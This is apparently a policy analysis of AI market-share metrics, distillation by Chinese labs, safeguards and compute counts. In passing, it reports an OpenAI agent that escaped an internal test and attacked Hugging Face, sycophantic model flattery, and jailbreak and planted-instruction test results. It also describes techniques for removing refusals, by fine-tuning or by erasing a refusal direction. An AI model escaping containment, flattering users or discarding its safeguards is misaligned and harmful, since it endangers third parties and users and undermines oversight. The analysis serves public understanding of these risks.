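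To limit misuse without blocking requests, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, but it was still much better at hacking than the company's previous model, which had scored 33 percent.

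Removing knowledge from an open-weight model is a safeguard that stays in place when somebody downloads the model, unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers. But defenders lose the same knowledge, and Moonshot can't restore it for a hospital it trusts. Any loss of tokens didn't keep the model from ranking among the top nine on OpenRouter's leaderboard within a month of its release.

### Did the June limits cost market share?

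The American government's order of 12 June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market but left Opus 4.8 and other Anthropic models available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to roughly 100 American organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model".

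Critics warned that the limits would carry a heavy commercial cost. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." The security researcher Niels Provos told Politis that the limits were pushing companies around the world towards cheap Chinese open-weight models.

The dates don't fit a sudden loss of customers. Chinese models were already far ahead on OpenRouter in early April, and the streak of weekly leads that Xinhua celebrated in July began in late April, more than six weeks before the order. Traders Union gives a figure for the first half of June, a period that fell almost entirely before the order.

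| Period in 2026 | Chinese tokens for each American token, leading models |
|---|---|
| 30 March–5 April | 4.3 |
| First half of June (top twenty models) | 2 |
| 7–13 September | 2.8 |
| 5–11 October | 4.6 |
| 16–22 November | 5.8 |

The June figure covers more models than the others, which probably makes the American position look better, so the rise between June and September may not be real. The steepest change came in October and November, at least three months after Fable 5 returned, so price is a more likely cause than the model's absence. In the week of 16 November, one cheap DeepSeek model handled more than three times as many tokens as all the American models in the published total.

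A slower effect is harder to rule out. Foreign companies learned in June that Washington could remove a model overnight, and some may have spent the summer preparing to switch. Weekly token counts by customers' countries would help test this, because the drop should be largest outside the United States. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than two weeks, so few businesses could have depended on it. A similar order against a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would do much more damage.

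It is also doubtful that the order improved safety much. Tests by Anthropic, the government and Amazon found that the jailbreak reported in Fable 5 also worked on weaker models, according to Info-Tech Research Group. Krishnan defended the intervention by saying that the government had been caught by surprise and needed time to protect places such as water treatment plants, which may not have large security budgets. He wanted officials to see such models "maybe a few days" before attackers do, which would sacrifice far fewer tokens than a 19-day suspension. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) concluded that the changeable approach was "not a win for security". A rule that companies know in advance would let them plan for a delay and give their customers less reason to look for another supplier.

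### Anthropic's November delay

At the end of November, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and the security of its weights, or parameters. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

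In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. The number is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If it kept this up throughout the rapid progress that the same forecasters expect, they predict it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the forecasters' model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37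 days.

Six weeks is 35 percent of a 120-day sales period, so the training delay could lose Anthropic a good deal of business if its rivals keep to their schedules. The internal wait would not reduce the tokens sold to customers, because the company could sell the model in the meantime. A token target would therefore discourage the training delay but not the internal wait, although the wait does more to slow dangerous capabilities.

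That comparison is a little unfair because the training delay was mainly meant to secure and align the next model, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive can't measure whether the extra six weeks make the model harder to steal. Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, but a single morning's share price is weak evidence about customers.

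### Models that please

A lab can also gain tokens by making its model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and endorses what they already believe. This failure differs from weak filters because it harms the user who enjoys the conversation.

The best-known example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and validated users' anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

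*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) later reported that users in the trial were more likely to come back to the flattering version daily. Return visits add to token volume, so a company with a target for use would have counted that trial as a success.

Later experiments suggest that the appeal of flattery is general. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated those answers as better, trusted the model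 more and were more willing to use it again.

Slightly longer conversations use many more tokens. Human users on OpenRouter average six turns per conversation. If every turn is the same length and flattery adds a seventh turn, the conversation uses a third more tokens, because the model processes the first six again. Flattery probably matters less for agents, which now account for most of OpenRouter's tokens, because their users want a finished job. It matters more in consumer apps, which make up much of ByteDance's and Google's token totals.

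OpenAI did withdraw the update, which shows that other pressures can outweigh the appeal of more use. Users mocked the model in public, and its flattery was obvious. A subtler version that raised daily use by a few percent might have stayed in place, particularly at a company that didn't measure sycophancy before release.

### Does trust win customers?

Defenders of a volume target can reply that unsafe products eventually lose customers, so a lab would protect its users to keep its share. Amodei uses the phrase "Race to the Top" for a related claim. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He claims only that something similar happens "sometimes" with customers, though he has a reason to claim more.

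Some surveys support the reply. Menlo Ventures' *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* asked 600 corporate technology buyers why they had changed models. Security and safety came first at 46 percent, followed by price at 44 and performance at 42. The survey is old for this market, and Menlo invests in Anthropic. The survey also combines security with safety, which a buyer may value very differently. A bank, for example, wants its data kept private but gains little from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus.

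In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using any that falls short of minimum practices. A supplier with good evidence of reliability should find it easier to sell to those agencies. But these rules mostly protect the people affected by an agency's decisions, and do little about misuse by other customers of the same model.

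Spending data point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Closed models, which carry the strictest filters, took nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter in late November. Sacks called the leading closed labs "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), while arguing that their safeguards made them less competitive. Strict filters evidently haven't driven away the customers who pay most. But closed models are also the most capable, so customers may be paying for capability in spite of the filters.

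Comparing sales of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be a much better test of how much customers value or resent the filters, if anyone could buy either. They were the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Anthropic can't safely sell both to everyone, because the people most eager to buy Mythos would include the attackers the filters are meant to stop.

Safeguards can also make businesses trust a supplier less. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* treats this retention as a risk for buyers to weigh. In this case, commercial pressure led to a better safeguard. By September, according to Axios, Anthropic was offering businesses an alternative that it said gave protections equivalent to keeping no data while still allowing it to police misuse.

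Trust therefore seems to attract customers when they benefit from it themselves, through accurate answers, data privacy and agents that don't delete their files. A volume target would reward those qualities to some extent. Customers don't have the same reason to pay for safeguards that protect everyone else, much as drivers pay more readily for their own airbags than for cleaner exhaust.

### Work that earns no tokens

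Much of the most important safety work does not involve customers. Alignment research can raise sales if it makes a product more reliable, but its larger purpose is to make future systems safe. A lab that publishes a good method also gives it to its rivals. If every lab adopts the method, all their models become safer and no lab's market share changes. Amodei wants this kind of copying. A country competing for share would have a reason to keep the method secret or leave the research to others.

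A token count gives no credit for keeping model weights secure. If a thief copies an American model's weights, the owner loses no tokens that day, and its customers notice nothing. The thief can then run the model without filters. Tokens are usually credited to the country that trained the model, so any of the thief's use that appeared in a public count would raise the American share. The guards, audits and restricted networks that could have prevented the theft would appear only as expenses.

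Models can also cause harm before they have any customers. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July was an OpenAI model that escaped during an internal test. OpenAI has since brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate (OpenAI, 2026). Stronger containment would have prevented the break-in without changing OpenAI's token sales. If a national count included internal use, closer oversight might lower it, because staff would stop some experiments early.

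The benefit of preventing a rare disaster barely shows up in any statistic. Suppose a safeguard reduces a country's tokens by 1 percent and halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The loss of tokens appears every month. Over ten years, there is only about a half percent chance that the safeguard prevents a disaster, and nobody could be sure that it had. An official who dropped the safeguard would very probably retire with a better record, even though dropping it could be a terrible decision if the catastrophe would kill millions of people.

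A target set as a share of the world's tokens doesn't reward a government for preventing a disaster that would reduce AI use equally everywhere. If an AI-assisted attack frightened the whole world into using half as many tokens, every country could keep the share it had before. A target set in total tokens would give a far-sighted government a reason to prevent the attack, since a disaster would presumably reduce its token count.

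## Distillation and open weights

Through distillation, a company can copy much of what a rival's model does without stealing its weights. It asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. If each token counts for the country that trained the model, the country that trained the copy gets full credit for the copy's use, and the country that trained the original gets none.

### How a copy is made

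The developer of the weaker "student" model collects a large set of tasks, such as programming problems. It sends them to the stronger "teacher" model, saves the answers, and throws out any that are wrong or useless. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. At each position the student gives every possible next token a probability, and the training software adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's token more likely. Over a whole answer, the software tries to reduce this sum:

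L = −Σ ln p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the student gave the kth token of the teacher's answer. A token with a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3 to the sum, and one at 50 percent adds 0.7.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's whole set of probabilities. AI companies don't show customers enough information to do that. The newsletter Interconnects describes today's version as a kind of synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model. The teacher can also score the student's outputs.

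A small 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows the whole process. According to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, the researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used GPT-4o mini to translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples.

Copying a model costs less because the original lab has already paid for the failed experiments and for the computing its model used to find good answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Training the student model still takes a lot of computing, and the student doesn't acquire all of the teacher's abilities.

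Suppose one lab spends 200 million dollars developing a skill, another spends 10 million copying it, and each expects to sell 2 quadrillion tokens. The first has to earn 10 cents on every million tokens to recover that money, while the second needs half a cent. Agent use on OpenRouter cost an average of 12 cents per million tokens in early November 2026, so this difference could decide which lab gets the customers.

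### Who gets the credit

The teacher model's country can count the tokens used in distillation toward its market share, but a popular student model goes on to serve far more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for earlier campaigns. On that assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro handled on OpenRouter in one week of November.

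To divide the credit for a distilled model fairly between two countries, an analyst would need to know how much of the student's ability came from the teacher, which nobody has measured.

Some tokens could count for both countries. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work, including almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot forwarded in one ten-day period. A ranking by model name would credit those tokens to Moonshot's Kimi, and Anthropic's total would include them too. The effect on any ranking would be tiny, since 300,000 requests would contain only 26 billion tokens at the average length of an agent's request on OpenRouter.

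Heavy use can also supply material for distillation. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, saved developers' conversations with it and replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that this was partly why Xiaomi ran the trial, because most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. If so, giving away tokens raised Xiaomi's volume and helped it build the next model.

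### How much Chinese labs have taken

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gave volumes for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
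|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May–July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May–July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The shorter periods may have been unusually busy, so the daily averages are only a rough comparison. DeepSeek's figure has changed the most. In February, Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, a number Interconnects considered too small to noticeably affect a model. The July figure is 80 times as high.

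In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of making distillation the "core" of their development strategy. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of 5.6 million dollars misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

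The point about cost is fair, but the claim about the "core" is weaker. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies wanted the data but don't measure how much it improved their models. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. Perhaps the agencies meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but those would not fit the stated period either.

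The advisory also links Moonshot's Kimi K3 to "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been available for at most about four weeks when K3 appeared on 16 July. That was long enough to collect many of its answers, but they could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

Distillation is not itself illegal, and labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a customer who does this may be breaking a contract. Using stolen credit cards or false identities to get access is a separate, more serious matter.

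AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation to American officials as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after the advisory, China's commerce ministry called distillation neutral and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry is right that American companies distil models too, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts.

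### Does distillation explain the narrower gap?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Interconnects gives some technical reasons to favor the second view. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. The student has to make those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing. Training on another model's answers can also unexpectedly make a student worse. But the newsletter also says distillation can quickly bring large gains in a skill that a lab hasn't yet learned to train. It estimated that the exchanges in the February disclosure totaled 150 to 400 billion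 tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully.

Anthropic's recent defences may provide a rough test of how much distillation helps Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports the company's early finding that distillers could now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. If distillation is the main reason for the narrower gap, Chinese models trained after the change should fall further behind, particularly at coding and agentic tasks. Michael Kratsios similarly argued in an April White House memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that copied abilities might not hold up as detection improved. The results will be hard to interpret because Washington has tightened chip controls at the same time, and Chinese labs can still buy old transcripts or copy another American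 company's model.

### Which safeguards survive copying

Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a distilled copy. This is certainly true of its filters, which are separate systems that read the traffic. A model trained on Claude's answers learns at most one thing from the filters, that some questions got no useful answer.

A student model could, however, learn Claude's own refusals like any other answer, if its developer collects them and keeps them in the training data. A lab that wants a model to code better has little reason to ask Claude about nerve agents, and it will probably discard any refusals it collects. The developer can also add its own restrictions. According to the February disclosure, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions.

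The student model may already have learned to refuse harmful requests, but further training can weaken those refusals. Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid much of its safety training. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened it, though less. A lab could therefore weaken its model's safeguards through distillation without intending to.

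*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, showed that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so a Chinese model distilled from Claude is unlikely to pick up hidden traits this way. The risk is higher when a lab distils its own models.

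Distillation may transfer dangerous skills more easily than safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even if the copied exchanges barely mention them, because better general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything. The explanation is plausible, though Anthropic gives no figures to support it and has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models.

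There is also evidence that filters can protect a skill from copying. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. So the least protected of the strong American models may determine which dangerous skills a distiller can get. A lab that loosens its filters to win customers weakens the protection its competitors' filters provide.

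### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read.

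Later tests found more capable Chinese models but did not settle the question of safeguards. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2 as "mixed". That model, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to an American model released six months earlier, and at cyber tasks it matched one released four months earlier.

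*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on tests that CAISI and its British counterpart ran in July, before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. In a test using 41 vulnerabilities in software that runs code on web pages, K3 scored 32 percent and never reached the level at which an attacker can run any code they like. The other test was a 32-step attack on a practice network of about 20 machines. K3 completed one run in ten and averaged 17 steps, according to a summary on the website Tabbit (2026).

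The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best American models, and that its safeguards blocked neither kind of attack. The article suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. This would fit Zhipu's experience with Fable, since a student model can't learn attacks that its teacher's filters withhold. It would also mean that American safeguards partly limited the hacking ability of K3, which has few safeguards of its own.

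These tests can't show whether distillation caused the weak safeguards. A lab that skimped on safety training would get the same result even with original data. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train two student models from the same base model, one with a teacher's answers and one without, and compare their refusals.

The K3 figures are also imprecise, because with one success in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The testers haven't published their full prompts and tools, so others can't repeat the work exactly. They also used a hosted version of K3, and Moonshot has forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, so Claude could have answered some of the test requests. Nothing suggests that it did, and K3's willingness to attack makes it unlikely, but running the downloaded weights would rule it out.

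CAISI's independence is another concern. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the American AI Exports Program, so the department that tests Chinese models has an interest in selling American ones. Its leadership has also been unstable. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that the centre's new head, Collin Burns, was ousted after four days in April. He also asked why CAISI had recently stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Better test results would not remove these concerns, but other countries' institutes could check CAISI's methods if it published them.

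### What the defences cost researchers

Labs mainly try to protect a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers, because these make especially good training material. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's steps and an encrypted copy of the original. On several models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a customer who edits the earlier part of a conversation also gets an error or loses the reasoning that followed. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use too, asks some customers to prove their identity, and bans those who don't.

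EconoTimes reports that these measures block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, but the measures still make some research harder. Interconnects notes that prominent early work on reasoning used the steps that Google's Gemini displayed before Google hid them. Anyone studying whether a model's reasoning reveals an intention to deceive now sees only a summary. On Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created the encrypted reasoning, or a linked one, can use it. A research group that tries to continue another group's conversation therefore tests the model under different conditions.

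The restriction can also raise the token count. Anthropic warns that customers who choose to drop the reasoning may use significantly more output tokens, presumably because the model has to repeat that reasoning.

Hidden changes to answers would do more damage to research than visible blocks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it told users whenever a suspected distillation request went to a weaker model. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* drew attention to a separate restriction that the launch announcement had left out. Fable would give less effective help with requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts" its replies, and many researchers agreed. Anthropic apologised within days and made the restriction visible.

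Three months later, the American agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. This is a clever way to spoil stolen training data, because the distiller may not notice. But a safety researcher who sends thousands of similar questions from a new account can look much like a distiller. If the lab quietly alters the answers, the researcher may publish false findings about the model. Labs could avoid this by registering outside testers and promising them unaltered answers, though they would have to check who the testers are.

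### Once anyone can download it

Distilling a closed model can be slow and expensive, but many of the Chinese companies accused of it publish their own models' weights. Anyone can then use those models without distilling anything.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or log how people use them, so it can't detect someone who spends a week planning an attack. Users can also remove the safeguards. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals in 13 open chat models depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity, a pattern of numbers that anyone with the weights can erase. The altered models answered harmful requests and otherwise worked much as before.

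The same freedom helps ordinary customers. A company with its own copy of a model keeps its records in-house and doesn't have to worry about a sudden government order like the one against Fable 5. Researchers can examine the model's internal activity, which closed labs hide, and repeat a test on exactly the same version. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less, and that using the best models for everyday work is excessive.

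For routine tasks, these benefits seem much larger than the risks. The balance changes when a model can help someone find new weaknesses in widely used software. GLM-5.2 matched the cyber ability of an American model released four months earlier. If that delay is typical, a closed lab's filters keep a hacking skill from becoming widely available for about four months. The delay can last longer if the open-weight developer also takes precautions, as Moonshot later did by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. Four months is enough time to repair a known fault in a web browser, but probably not to replace old control systems in water plants.

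The period before a developer publishes a model's weights is the last good chance to stop a dangerous release. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. During those eleven days, government testers could examine the model while Moonshot could still decide to withhold the weights. A company competing for token share has a reason to shorten that interval.

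Public counts exclude tokens processed on private machines, so China's measured share falls if an insurer moves a billion tokens a month from a hosting company to its own servers, even though the insurer still uses the same Chinese model for the same work. The counts also exclude the use that is hardest to supervise, such as a criminal gang running the model in a rented flat.

A token target could encourage or discourage open weights, depending on the counting rule. If tokens are credited to the model's country, publishing weights lets hosting companies worldwide add to that country's share. If they are credited to the host's country, a Chinese developer that publishes weights may mostly be helping American cloud companies, so its government would prefer it to keep the model closed and sell access. By encouraging closed models, the second rule would preserve logs and the power to withdraw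 a model, but many customers would lose the independence they want.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

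Under these rules, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in an Indonesian data centre, but it could serve the same Indonesian customers from Shanghai without a licence. Both arrangements would produce the same tokens, and Chinese officials call the second a token export. The exemption doesn't prove that Beijing wrote the rules to increase these exports, since requiring a licence for every foreign user of an app would be impractical anyway.

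The distinction makes some sense for safety, since a company keeps more control over a model on its own machines than over a copy abroad. But the exemption depends on how customers reach the model, and a company could qualify without monitoring anything. The exemption also leaves Chinese labs open to the problem American labs have now, because a foreign competitor could buy answers through the exempt interface and use them to distil the restricted model.

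## Compute share

Some analysts compare countries by compute share, their fraction of the world's AI computing capacity, because even a distilled model needs chips for training and use. The United States is far ahead of China on this measure, even in weeks when Chinese models handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter. Many of those models run on American chips.

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, usually Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. A country's share is then:

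C(c) = Σ n(i, c) × q(i) ÷ Σ n(i) × q(i)

Here n(i, c) is the number of chips of type i credited to country c, n(i) is the number in the world, and q(i) is the chip's peak speed divided by the H100's. The *AI Chip Owners* database, from the research group Epoch AI, gives Google's TPUv7 a q of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed comes from the chip's specification sheet. Chips run slower in practice, and Huawei's probably fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature.

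### Who owns the chips and where they are

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, and their share had fallen over time.

By location, China has about twice that share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The two estimates use different data and periods, so the difference between them doesn't mean that foreigners own half the chips in China. But the two measures can count the same chips toward different countries. For example, chips that an American company runs in Qatar add to the American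 share by ownership and to Qatar's by location.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures it in gigawatts, which puts China's share at about 11 percent. Chinese companies mostly own Huawei chips and the weakened chips that Nvidia designed to satisfy export controls. These presumably do less computation per watt, so measuring by power overstates China's share of computing capacity.

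Analysts can also credit compute to the chip's designer. Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of the world total in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Crediting compute to the place of manufacture would assign nearly all of it to Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

Epoch's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips, which could substantially change China's share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The same report implies that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, out of about 22 million worldwide.

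| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 5% |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 13% |

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators have found somewhere between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling. Trade records narrow the range only a little. Researchers at C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments worth 13.4 million dollars, which they say almost certainly understates the true volume, while American prosecutors allege a single scheme worth 2.5 billion dollars. Even at the top of Epoch's range, China would have far less compute than the United States.

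### China's official figures

China publishes a national total for computing power in exaflops, or billions of billions of calculations per second. 周 and 赵 (2026) report in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* that the official figure was 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. The United States has no official total, because private companies own most of its hardware and measure it in different ways.

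The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an earlier official total of 1,882 exaflops with China's far smaller presence on the Top500 list of supercomputers. Much of the difference comes from how computing power is counted. Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines to the list, and the list measures performance on a more demanding kind of calculation. Measured that way, the 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230.

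Epoch's estimates are a better comparison. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, says the official total is measured in 16-bit calculations. An H100 can do about a thousandth of an exaflop at that precision, so the September figure would equal about 2.6 million H100s.

The same conversion gives a rough check on the smuggling estimate. Hu Jianbo, who heads China's National Institute of Data Development, put the country's capacity at 2,400 exaflops in June 2026, up 50.9 percent since the end of 2025, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That implies about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which falls between Epoch's estimates of 1.2 million without smuggled chips and 1.9 million with them. This gives the smuggling estimate some support, though the two counts may not cover the same hardware. China's industry ministry also gave a lower figure for June, 2,185 exaflops.

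The ministry also has a target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). This national AI target sets an amount of capacity rather than a share of the world's. To reach it, China's capacity would need to grow by only 37 percent a year from September 2026 to the end of 2030. If the world's capacity merely doubled each year over that period, China could reach its target at the end of 2030 and still lose four fifths of its share. At its recent pace, China would reach the target by about the spring of 2028.

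Installed capacity may also sit idle. Xinhua put the utilization of China's computing facilities at 71.4 percent in June. That figure measures how full the racks were, and chips in a full rack may still be idle.

### Why some analysts prefer to count chips

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity without its owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Outsiders could not estimate the site's daily token output this way, because the same hardware could run a small model quickly or a large one slowly.

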